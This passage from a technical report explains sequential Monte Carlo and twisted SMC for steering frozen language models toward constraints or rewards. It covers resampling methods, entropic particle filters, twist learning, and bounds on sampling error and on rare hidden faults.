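Published systems often use few particles. Loula and colleagues report most results with 10, although they also tried 5 and 50. A task requires more particles when the proposal is further from the target. Loula and colleagues note that for importance sampling, the number required grows exponentially with the KL divergence KL(σ‖q). In the a/b example with masking as the proposal, the divergence is 1.75 and its exponential is about 6, so a few dozen particles are plenty. For ten pairs in a row, the divergence is ten times as large and its exponential is about 41 million. Resampling helps because it splits this large problem into ten small ones. In Loula and colleagues' experiments, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as importance sampling on three of four tasks.

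A better proposal can also reduce the number of particles needed. Lew and colleagues had a model write sentences that were probable under both of two different prompts. Drawing tokens from a proposal that used both prompts gave better samples than drawing from one prompt and accounting for the other only in the weights, although both versions had the same target.

The sampler can extend each particle by a block of several tokens before comparing them, rather than comparing them after every token. For Python, Loula and colleagues used one line of code as the block, so the sampler compares particles only when each has finished a line. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used blocks of 64 tokens for code, which a program can test in small pieces, and 512 for mathematics, where a scorer needs to see more of the reasoning to judge it well. Longer blocks give the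 sampler more evidence for each comparison but delay the point at which it can drop a bad text.

The threshold for resampling is usually a fraction of N, such as N/3 in the work of Loula and colleagues. Resampling after every step would discard particles unnecessarily when the weights are nearly equal. With ten equally weighted particles, for example, ten independent draws leave out any given particle with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about a third of the particles are lost on average.

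That loss comes from drawing each place independently, which is called multinomial resampling. Systematic resampling avoids most of it. It lays the shares end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks one random starting point, and sets N evenly spaced pointers from there, each of which copies the particle whose share it lands on. A particle whose share equals 2.4 places gets two or three copies, and ten particles with equal shares all survive. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) lists systematic resampling with stratified and residual resampling, which also add less random noise than independent draws.

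All of these schemes can still fill the pool with identical copies. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) argues that duplicates accumulate exactly where the weights have collapsed, and prunes without replacement instead. Lew and colleagues used a similar method in 2023. Their sampler makes several copies of each particle, extends each copy separately, and then cuts the enlarged pool back to N. It always keeps the heaviest particles and chooses among the rest at random, adjusting the weights to compensate. The procedure closely resembles beam search but preserves the target distribution.

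### When the particles collapse

Resampling relies on early scores, which can be wrong. Suppose that in the a/b example a scorer mistakenly scores a at 0.9 and b at 0.1 after the first token. With unlimited particles the mistake would do no harm, because the next weight divides by the same score and cancels it. With nine particles on a and one on b, however, b's share after the first token is only 1.2%. A bootstrap filter then drops b with 88% probability, and if it does, the correction at the next token cannot restore it.

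Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found this problem in mathematical reasoning. Their filter uses a process reward model, a network trained to score partial solutions. On 128 competition problems, its scores after 1,000 tokens were consistently higher than the proportion of continuations that reached the right answer. The first steps of a solution carry little information about the last, so early scores should be cautious and nearly equal, but these differed enough for a few particles to take over the pool.

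The effective sample size falls sharply when this happens. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, runs in which it stayed high found the right answer more often. But it only serves as a warning at the moment of resampling. Afterwards all weights are equal again, so it returns to N even if every particle is a copy of the same text. *Keep the Lineages Alive* points out this mismatch for diffusion language models, another type of text generator, and looks directly at how many separate lines of descent survive.

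Entropic particle filtering, the remedy that Giannone and colleagues propose, makes resampling less decisive while the evidence is weak. It divides the rewards by a temperature before turning them into shares:

temperature = (N / effective sample size) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. The filter applies the formula only in the first half of the run, and only when the effective sample size is at most half of N. Under those conditions the temperature is never below 1, so it can only flatten the shares.

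Giannone and colleagues illustrate a collapse with four particles whose shares are 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which give an effective sample size of 1.08. One tenth of the way through the run, the temperature is 3.69 × 0.9, or about 3.3, and tempering changes the shares to 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14. Systematic resampling would give the first particle three or four of the four places under the original shares. Under the tempered shares, it gives that particle two or three, so at least one other particle is kept.

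An optional second part, look-ahead modulation, is meant to make the filter less shortsighted. Before resampling, each particle generates one further step, the reward model scores it, and the filter multiplies the particle's share by that score, then discards the extra step. This could add 50% to the computation in the worst case, but in practice the filter needed it at only 10 to 12% of steps.

The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over runs with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

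| Model and year | Best-of-N | Plain particle filter | Entropic particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

The entropic filter leads in five of the six rows, usually by about one problem. In the second row the relative gain is more than 60%, but that is less than one additional problem out of 30. Look-ahead raised the two Qwen3-1.7B results to 25.6 and 23.0. The benefit was mixed on easier tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 60.2% to 66.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while the larger one gained less than a point. Neither improved on grade-school arithmetic.

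The benefit of exploration also depends on how long solutions can be. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per solution, Qwen3-1.7B solved 26.6% of the 2025 problems with the plain filter and 38.9% with the entropic filter. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the plain filter was slightly ahead, at 20.0% against 18.9%. The plain filter tended to settle on short answers, which is enough when there is no space for long ones.

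Giannone and colleagues describe the entropic filter's advantage as greatest with few particles, but their results don't consistently support this. On the 2024 problems, the smallest Qwen2.5 model did better with the plain filter at two particles, where there is hardly any diversity to protect, and at four, but did better with the entropic filter at 16 and 32.

Because the filter flattens the shares without compensating in the weights, and returns the solution with the highest reward at the end, it searches for a good answer and no longer samples from the target distribution. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but it would matter to someone who wanted to preserve the base model's range of styles. The method also can't help when the reward model is consistently wrong rather than just overconfident. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain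 Verifiability* (2026) applies a related adjustment without a reward model, using the language model's own uncertainty as the score. That score is even noisier, and without the adjustment, a momentary dip in uncertainty could pull the whole pool towards a flawed line of reasoning.

A different remedy repairs the pool after resampling. A Metropolis-Hastings move proposes a change to one particle and accepts it with a probability that leaves the target distribution intact. In the a/b example, the move could draw a fresh text from the masked proposal and accept it with probability

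min(1, new weight / old weight).

Since *a* has weight 0.01 and *b* has weight 0.8, a newly drawn *b* always replaces an *a*, but a newly drawn *a* replaces a *b* only once in 80 times. If each of the ten particles gets two such moves, the chance of never drawing *b* falls from 35% to 0.9³⁰, about 4%. Starting with 30 particles would give the same chance in this tiny case. In a long text, however, a move takes much less computation than a new particle because it can rewrite only the last block and keep everything before it.

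Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use moves of this kind with 16 particles. After resampling, their sampler finds duplicates with a low reward and tries up to two new versions of the last block for each. To compare an old version with a new one, it generates two continuations of each and uses them to estimate how well that version is likely to end. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy over plain SMC with the same rewards, block sizes and number of particles, from 71.0% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 78.7% to 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

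Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. On half of the programming problems, plain SMC stopped improving at 73% once it had 16 particles, while the version with moves reached 94% with 144,000 tokens per problem. However, unit tests supplied part of the reward and also decided the final score, so the result partly measures how well the sampler searches for code that passes tests. The moves also target a somewhat different distribution from the weights, so the standard guarantee that moves leave the target distribution unchanged does not hold. Plain SMC had neither the moves, which repair the pool of particles, nor the trial continuations, which look ahead, so the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

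## Estimating how a partial text will end

Trial continuations provide a way to estimate scores for partial texts, since many potentials can score only complete ones. A sentiment classifier needs the whole review, for example, and a mathematics checker needs the final answer. Without a score for partial texts, the sampler has to treat them all as equally good. If it also draws its tokens from the base model, all the importance weights stay at 1 until the last token. Better resampling cannot help in that case, and SMC does no better than drawing N complete texts and weighting them at the end. If one text in a thousand qualifies, a run with ten particles has about a 99% chance of producing no qualifying text.

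A twist function estimates the average potential of a partial text's completions. Statisticians already knew this technique as twisted SMC. Zhao and colleagues applied it to language models for cases where the potential scores only the finished text, and trained a neural network to make the estimate.

### The optimal twist

At every step, the particles should resemble the beginnings of texts from the target distribution. The target's probability for a beginning x_≤t is the total probability of all the texts that start with it:

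σ(x_≤t) = p0(x_≤t) · ψ*(x_≤t) / Z, where ψ*(x_≤t) = Σ p0(y | x_≤t) · φ(x_≤t, y).

The sum runs over every possible continuation y. The factor ψ* is the optimal twist, the average potential of the texts that the base model would produce from this beginning. It is unrelated to the ψ in the rejection-sampling formula above. For a hard constraint, ψ* is the probability that the base model would satisfy the constraint if it finished the text unaided. For the empty text, ψ* equals Z.

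The optimal twist also follows a recursion from one token to the next:

ψ*(x_≤t) = Σ p0(v | x_≤t) · ψ*(x_≤t, v).

Here the sum runs over the vocabulary, and the twist of a complete text is φ. Working backwards from the end would give exact values, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text missing its last two tokens has 2.5 billion possible endings. Practical methods therefore approximate the twist.

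With a reward model, the optimal twist is the average of exp(βr), which can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose one beginning always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 10 once in a hundred times and to 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.1, but with β = 1 its twist is only about 2.7, while the second's is 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221. The target distribution favours the second beginning because it sometimes leads to a very high reward. A network that predicted average reward would steer the sampler away from that beginning.

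### Using the twist to draw tokens

A sampler can use the twist in place of the missing partial scores when it updates the importance weights, so that resampling favours beginnings with good prospects. It can also use the twist earlier, when it draws each token:

q(x_t | x_<t) = p0(x_t | x_<t) · ψ(x_≤t) / Σ p0(v | x_<t) · ψ(x_<t, v).

Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal. They prove that, for a given set of twists, it minimizes the variance of the next step's weights. Token masking is the special case in which the twist is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for forbidden ones.

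In the a/b example, the optimal twists after the first token are 0.01 for a and 0.8 for b. This proposal therefore draws b with probability 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.089, or about 90%, and then draws only good endings, so a single particle samples exactly from the target.

At each step, the proposal multiplies the importance weight by

Σ p0(v | x_<t) · ψ(x_<t, v) / ψ(x_<t).

With optimal twists, the recursion makes this factor equal to 1, so the weights stay equal and resampling is unnecessary. Approximate twists make the factor vary between particles, so the sampler resamples as before.

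The proposal requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. A suitable network can compute them all in one pass, just as a language model computes its probabilities. At the last token, the true potential φ could replace the twist, but φ may come from a separate reward model, which is impractical to run once for each of 50,000 possible tokens. The sampler therefore uses the network's estimate ψ there too, then multiplies the weight by φ(x)/ψ(x) for the one text it has drawn.

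Wrong twists, like other partial scores, cancel by the end of the text and leave the target unchanged. Each particle ends with a total weight of p0(x)·φ(x)/q(x), apart from adjustments at resampling. Suppose a bad network swaps the two twists in the example, assigning 0.8 to a and 0.01 to b. The proposal then draws b only once in 721 tries on average, but a particle with b gets 6,400 times the weight of a particle with a. With many thousands of particles, b regains its 90% share. With ten, the sampler misses b in about 99% of runs. A bad twist therefore makes the sampler need more particles, but no number of particles can make up for a twist of zero on a beginning that could still succeed.

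Some samplers follow an estimated twist and skip the correction. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a limit on the resulting error. They work with the logarithm of the twist, which reinforcement learning researchers call the soft value function. If the reward, multiplied by β, always lies between −B and B, the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most

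(e^(2B) / 2) · √(sum over all steps of the mean squared error in the log twist).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. For B = 1 and 100 steps, keeping it below 0.1 requires a typical error of about 0.003 per step. For B = 5, the factor in front of the square root is about 11,000, so the bound is useless unless the estimates are nearly perfect. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case. Still, a sampler that skips the correction passes the network's mistakes on to the output, and more computation at generation time does not remove them.

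### Training a network to estimate the twist

Zhao and colleagues compare four ways to train a twist network while the base model stays frozen. The methods differ mainly in the texts they need for training.

Their own method is contrastive twist learning. A network with parameters θ assigns a twist ψ_θ to every beginning, and multiplying the base model by that twist gives a distribution π_θ(x_≤t), proportional to p0(x_≤t)·ψ_θ(x_≤t). The method minimises

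KL(σ(x_≤t) ‖ π_θ(x_≤t)), summed over all positions t.

To reduce the divergence at one position, it changes the parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ψ_θ(x_≤t) under σ) − (average of ∇ log ψ_θ(x_≤t) under π_θ),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ increases a quantity fastest. In words, each update raises the twist for beginnings of target texts and lowers it for beginnings that the current twist produces. The two terms cancel once the distributions agree. In the a/b example, a network that starts with equal twists produces b 10% of the time, while the target has b 90% of the time. The first update therefore raises the log twist of b with a strength of about 0.8 and lowers that of a by the same amount. Training stops changing them when the twist of b is 80 times that of a.

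This order of the KL divergence heavily penalises a network that gives almost no probability to a beginning found in the target. Zhao and colleagues hope this will stop the sampler from dropping good beginnings because of imperfect early twists.

Finding target texts for the first average is the difficult part. If the base model satisfies the constraint reasonably often, rejection sampling provides exact samples from the target. Otherwise, the developer runs SMC with the current twist and weights the finished texts by their true potential, so the network learns from its own samples. Contrastive learning handled this situation better than the alternatives in the tests, but it works only if some of those samples already score well.

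Soft Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, trains the network to satisfy the recursion. It penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the recursion's two sides and, at the last token, between log ψ and log φ. The recursion holds for every text, so the method needs no target texts and suits tasks that lack good examples. However, information about the ending reaches earlier tokens only one step at a time, through the network's own estimates. Under a hard constraint, φ can be 0, where the logarithm is undefined, so a small positive number has to replace it.

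SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish the beginnings of target texts from those of base-model texts. The log-odds of a perfect classifier equal the log of the optimal twist plus a constant. The base model can generate as many negative examples as needed, so SIXO suits tasks where exact target texts are also easy to obtain.

FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will satisfy the condition. The developer samples complete texts from the base model, scores each one, and uses every beginning of each text as a training example. The method is simple, but the potential must lie between 0 and 1, and the base model must satisfy the condition fairly often, because if only one text in 100,000 qualifies, nearly every training label is "no".

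Replacing the base model's last layer with a new one that outputs twists takes the least computation, but in the tests it gave worse results than larger networks. A small three-layer network on top of the frozen model usually worked well and added little computation. For the harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues trained a complete second copy of the model, which roughly doubled the computation for each token.

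### Rollouts and process reward models

The optimal twist can also be estimated directly from its definition, without training. In a rollout estimate, the sampler finishes a partial text several times with the base model and averages the scores of the completions. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that using this estimate instead of the exact twist adds only a small error, which vanishes as the number of completions grows. Rollouts require only a scorer for complete texts, so they suit new tasks and rewards that change too often to justify training a network.

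Rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a partial text, can take far more computation than generating the text itself. For a text of 200 tokens, running a rollout to the end after every token adds 19,900 tokens per particle, while running one after every 50 tokens adds only 300. To reduce the computation, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use rollouts only in the moves that repair low-reward duplicates, and compute the ordinary importance weights without look-ahead. They also limit each rollout to a fixed number of blocks. A rollout that stops early may not contain the final answer, so this version relies partly on scores for unfinished text.

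Rollouts also estimate small twists poorly. If a beginning has a true twist of 0.01, there is a 90% chance that ten sampled continuations will all fail, giving an estimate of zero. The sampler may then drop a particle that could have succeeded. Adding a small constant to every estimate prevents zeros, but the estimates remain noisy.

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off for diffusion models, which turn noise into text over many steps. Extra continuations improved the twist and the rewards but increased sampling time proportionally. Its remedy was to train a network that predicts the twist in one pass, which moves the computation from generation to training.

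For mathematics, a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, can serve as a twist if its scores approximate the chance that the base model being steered will finish correctly. A process reward model trained on people's judgements of individual steps, or on another model's solutions, estimates something different. A step can be correct and still leave a problem that a weak model cannot finish. The overconfident early scores that Giannone and colleagues measured are an error of this kind.

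The sampler can use the scores in two ways, both of which can be sensible, but they define different targets. When the scores serve as twists, they cancel, and only the potential of the finished solution remains. The general target of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead multiplies the scores of all the partial texts together, and they stay in the result. Suppose a two-block solution scores 0.5 after the first block and 0.9 at the end. It counts for 0.9 if the scores are twists and the last score is the potential, but for 0.45 if the scores are multiplied. Under the product, an awkward start therefore lowers the solution's probability even if the finished solution is excellent.

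### Tests with stories, reviews and missing words

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a twist could help find rare texts. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the prompt was "Once upon a time, there was a". The target was limited to ten-token continuations that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing one such text from the base model can take hundreds of thousands of tries.

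Importance sampling from the base model generally found no samples that fit the target. SMC that drew tokens from the base model and used a learned twist for resampling needed a large number of particles to come close to the target. Drawing tokens from the twist-induced proposal came equally close with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no noticeable difference with this proposal, because the twist had already influenced each draw.

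The training used 5,000 updates with 1,000 sampled texts each, or five million texts in total. Rejection sampling, which succeeds about once in a few hundred thousand tries, would have found roughly ten to fifty toxic stories among that many texts. Training a twist therefore makes sense for someone who needs many samples, for example to test a model for rare failures, but not for someone who needs a handful. The network also learned nothing at the start of training until a toxic text appeared by chance.

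The second set of experiments compared the four twist methods with two that learn a proposal q directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, minimises KL(q‖σ). Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(σ‖q), using weighted samples to approximate the target σ.

The first of three tasks was to generate toxic stories again, now 20 tokens long, with the classifier's probability as a graded potential. In the second, GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. In the third, infilling, TinyStories had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given 10-token continuation. The table gives the KL divergence between one draw from each proposal and the target, so lower is better.

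| Method | Toxic stories, KL(q‖σ) | Toxic stories, KL(σ‖q) | Reviews, KL(q‖σ) | Reviews, KL(σ‖q) | Infilling, KL(q‖σ) | Infilling, KL(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
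| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

The two directions of the divergence measure different failures. KL(q‖σ) is high when the sampler produces texts that are improbable under the target, and KL(σ‖q) is high when the target contains texts that the sampler hardly ever produces. Suppose a target is split equally between two kinds of reply, and a sampler produces the second kind once in a million times. KL(q‖σ) is then 0.69, and it would stay about the same if the sampler never produced the second kind. KL(σ‖q) is 6.2, and it would grow without limit as the sampler's probability of producing the second kind approached zero. KL(σ‖q) is therefore the better measure for detecting missed modes, the kinds of good reply that a sampler has lost.

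On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖σ), at 0.98 compared with 1.11 for contrastive twists, while contrastive twists had the lowest KL(σ‖q), at 1.07 compared with 1.32 for PPO. As expected, each method did best on the divergence it minimises. The pattern is much stronger on infilling, where KL(q‖σ) was 19.37 for PPO and 23.93 for contrastive twists, and KL(σ‖q) was 14.07 for PPO and 8.87 for contrastive twists.

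DPG was best in both directions on infilling, probably because exact target texts were available there. Zhao and colleagues drew 25-token stories from the base model and treated the last ten tokens as given, so the first 15 were an exact sample for that ending. A further test on toxic stories compared equal numbers of exact and approximate target texts. Exact texts lowered DPG's KL(σ‖q) from 2.48 to 1.50 and that of contrastive twists from 3.22 to 2.68, but took much longer to collect. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact texts are available and contrastive learning when they are not.

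The differences on the first two tasks hardly matter in practice. The exponential rule for importance sampling implies that contrastive twists need about three particles on toxic stories and PPO needs about four. On infilling, DPG needs about 130 particles, contrastive twists need 7,000, and PPO needs more than a million.

To test the learning methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues had PPO and DPG train a network whose output they added to the frozen base model's log-probabilities, as the twist methods did. Importance sampling could use tokens drawn from any of the six proposals and correct for that proposal's errors. The table therefore shows which training objective gives a better proposal on short texts, not how a frozen model compares with a fine-tuned one. Contrastive learning is a reasonable default when exact samples are unavailable.

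One longer sample shows the limits of the potential. With a stronger preference for toxicity, twisted SMC produced a coherent story about a girl called Lily who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier gave it an 88% chance of being toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry". Few people would call the story toxic, and a better twist would only help the sampler find more texts like it.

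### How much training a frozen model still needs

Unlike rollouts, a learned twist has to be trained, even though twisted SMC leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The optimal twist is an average over one base model's completions under one potential, so a new base model or reward requires a new twist. Even a change in β requires one, because the average of exp(3r) is not the cube of the average of exp(r).

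A twist may also have to work for many prompts. The toxicity and review experiments used one prompt each, so their twists never had to generalise. The infilling network took the required continuation as an extra input, so it covered many targets, and its divergences were much higher. Infilling was also harder in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generalising. Still, a single twist network for all prompts has to compromise between them, as a fine-tuned model does.

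Later work makes the similarity to fine-tuning closer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a complete second language model q as the proposal and obtain the twist from it:

log ψ(x_≤t) = log q(x_t | x_<t) − log p(x_t | x_<t),

where p is the main model. This gives the twist the full capacity of a language model, while generating from q still requires running only one model. The formula is a log-ratio of a trained model to its reference model, like the one from which DPO derives a reward. Learning a twist in this form amounts to fine-tuning a copy of the model.

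In this form, contrastive learning and DPG make the same update on average, but they behaved differently on realistic prompts. When all the samples for a prompt were identical, DPG raised that text's probability and could get stuck producing it. In contrastive learning, the two terms cancelled, so the network didn't change. The experiments used 20,000 prompts and models with 135 million and one billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. The goal was to find bad outputs and make the main model less likely to produce them, so the main model's weights changed too.

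In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) also changed the base model, but for a different reason. They used TinyStories and a potential so strict that rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the base model's texts. With so few useful examples, a small twist network was hard to train with contrastive learning. A larger network might have done better, but the sampler must run the twist at every token, so a large one would be slow.

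To fix this, they fine-tuned the base model on the output of twisted SMC, trained a new twist for the changed model, and repeated the process. They kept the original target by multiplying the potential by the ratio of the old model's probability to the new one's. Two rounds lowered KL(σ‖q) from 7.97 to 7.03 and then 7.02. By the exponential rule, that reduces the number of particles needed for importance sampling from about 2,900 to about 1,100. The samples came closer to the target than those from models fine-tuned directly with DPO or GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. But the result supports combining fine-tuning with SMC, since the frozen model with a small learned twist had failed.

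A twist has an advantage over fine-tuning the only copy of a model because the original probabilities remain available. Importance weights can therefore correct the twist's errors, and a developer can switch the twist off. However, evidence on scale is limited, as the largest language model in these twist-learning experiments had one billion parameters. *When are likely answers right?* (2026), which uses rollouts in one of its sampling methods, lists learned twists as future work. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues applied look-ahead to models with seven billion parameters, but they used rollouts instead of training a twist.

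## Checking the samples and what can be guaranteed

A developer who steers a frozen model may want assurance that each returned text meets the constraint, that the texts as a whole follow the target distribution, and that this distribution captures what people want. An exact check on each finished text shows whether it meets the constraint. Theorems and measurements can bound how far the texts as a whole depart from the target distribution, although the bounds are often loose. The sampler's properties don't show whether the target captures what people want.

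### Texts that pass an exact check

If a program returns only texts that an exact checker has accepted, every returned text satisfies the constraint, regardless of the number of particles or the quality of the twist. But the program sometimes has nothing to return. If it draws N complete texts independently from the base model, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − Z)^N, where Z is the probability that a single draw satisfies the constraint. When Z is 0.01, 300 draws all fail about 5% of the time. SMC fails less often, but a run can still end with every importance weight at zero.

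A fine-tuned model whose outputs go through the same checker has the same guarantee as the steered frozen model. The two systems differ in how often they return nothing, and a fine-tuned model that nearly always satisfies the constraint may return an answer more often. Neither guarantee covers anything the checker doesn't test, such as whether a valid SQL query counts the right thing.

Safety can rarely be checked exactly, so guarantees about it usually apply to a learned score. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each reply of a frozen model a safety budget. A cost model scores unsafe content as the reply grows, and these scores are deducted from the budget. Once the budget runs out, the reply is assigned an infinite cost. They prove that any way of generating text with a finite expected cost under these rules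 stays within the budget with probability 1. Their implementation, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite cost with a large number and searches a limited set of continuations, guided by a small trained network. It gave safe replies 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The theorem covers an ideal search under a given cost model, and the Alpaca-7B result shows how far a practical search can fall short of that guarantee.

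In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small calibration set to estimate a penalty for safety violations, which they add to the reward. For methods that steer token by token, they call the result a heuristic and claim no exact guarantee.

### Rare events that nobody checks for

A different kind of guarantee covers faults that the checker cannot detect. Let E be any set of texts, for example all programs with a certain hidden security hole, and let the potential never exceed 1. The target probability of E is then

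σ(E) = Σ p0(x) · φ(x) / Z ≤ Σ p0(x) / Z = p0(E) / Z,

where both sums run over the texts in E. Suppose the base model produces the fault once in a million replies and satisfies the constraint once in a hundred. Under the target, the fault has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

The inequality becomes an equality when every text with the fault passes a hard constraint. If filtering removes 99% of the texts but none of the faulty ones, the fault becomes a hundred times as frequent. A constraint that few texts pass therefore gives a weak bound on everything it doesn't test. For a reward with a known maximum, the factor is the largest potential divided by Z. In the three-reply example from the beginning, with β = 3, this is e⁶/45.1, or about 8.95, which is the factor by which the probability of reply C rises, from 10% to 89.5%.

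The same reasoning underlies quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution. In this report's notation, the potential is 1 for the top tenth and 0 for the rest, so Z is 0.1 and 1/Z is 10.

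The cost can be anything non-negative, and nobody has to specify it. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends the approach when a safe policy is easy to describe but the costs are unknown. *when to use quantilization* explains that the cut-off takes this form because quantilizing obtains the most utility of all methods that raise no action's probability by more than a given factor.

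MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games, and both weaknesses carry over to language models. The factors multiply over successive decisions, so ten decisions with a factor of 10 each allow a factor of 10¹⁰ overall. An agent that filters each reply separately could accumulate risk in the same way. The bound also holds separately for each prompt, and a hostile prompt can make a normally rare fault common in the base model.

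Calculating the bound requires an estimate of p0(E), the fault's base rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million replies to a given prompt, a developer would need about three million replies without that fault. The inequality also covers unknown faults, but a developer cannot estimate their base rates without being able to recognise and count them.

### How close the samples come to the target

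The bound p0(E)/Z applies to the target distribution, which SMC only approximates. The total variation distance, defined earlier as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of texts, equals

½ · Σ |q(x) − σ(x)|.

If the sampler's output distribution q is within distance 0.1 of the target, the probability of the hidden fault could be as high as 0.0001 + 0.1, or about 10%. So an error that hardly matters for ordinary use can invalidate a guarantee about rare events.

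Classical results show that the distance shrinks to zero as the number of particles grows, but a developer has to choose a finite number. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that for SMC with the base model as its proposal and resampling at every step, the distance is at most

√( H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of particles, and H is the number of steps, each of which adds a token or a block of tokens.
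- C_act limits how strongly the target can favour any next step. No step may be more than C_act times as probable under the target as under the base model. In the a/b example C_act is 100, because a good ending after *a* has probability 0.01 under the base model and 1 under the target.
- C_χ² limits the error of the twist, using a measure called the χ² divergence. At each step this equals (average of ψ/ψ*) · (average of ψ*/ψ) − 1, where both averages run over beginnings of target texts. It is 0 for the optimal twist. It is 1 if, for example, the twist is 2.4 times too high for half of these beginnings and 2.4 times too low for the other half.

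For a short text of 32 tokens, with C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the numerator is 1,024 × 2 × 2 = 4,096. With 64 particles the bound is √(4,096/64) = 8, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 410,000 particles, and doubling the text's length quadruples that number.

The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but part of the dependence on length is real. Golowich and colleagues construct a case with the optimal twist and C_act = 2 in which the number of particles SMC needs still grows at least in proportion to √H. In this case, a single particle drawn from the twist-induced proposal would sample the target exactly. SMC does worse because it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so a particle's chance of survival depends on the other particles in the pool.

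Their remedy, SMC with rejection sampling, removes this interference. To fill the next pool, it picks a random particle from the current one, extends it by one step from the base model, and keeps the result with probability

ψ(new text) / (η · ψ(old text)).

It repeats this until it has N particles. η must be at least as large as the biggest rise in the twist over one step, and the expected work grows in proportion to η. The bound on the distance becomes the sum of √χ² over all steps, divided by √N. For the 32-token text, a C_χ² of 1 still requires about 102,000 particles to reach 0.1. If a good twist lowers C_χ² to 0.0001, eleven particles are enough, whereas the bound for ordinary SMC still requires more than 200,000.

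Madhow and colleagues also use rejection at each step, mainly for diffusion models. Exact rejection would waste most of its draws on steps with low twists, so they train a second function to predict how high the next twist is likely to be and use that prediction to set the acceptance probability. A parameter δ limits how often the twist exceeds the prediction. A smaller δ reduces the error but requires more draws.

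No refinement of this sort makes the number of particles independent of length when the twist is imperfect. Golowich and colleagues prove a limit for all particle filters without look-ahead, which choose the particles at each step without using scores from later steps. If the twist can be wrong by a factor of about 20, such a filter needs more than log H / (4 · log log H) particles once the number of steps, H, is large enough. This bound is below 2 for a million steps, so it hardly constrains practical systems. But it rules out a fixed number of particles that works for every length, and it gives a theoretical reason to try rollouts. Whether look-ahead removes the dependence on length is an open question.

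### Testing the theorem by switching prompts

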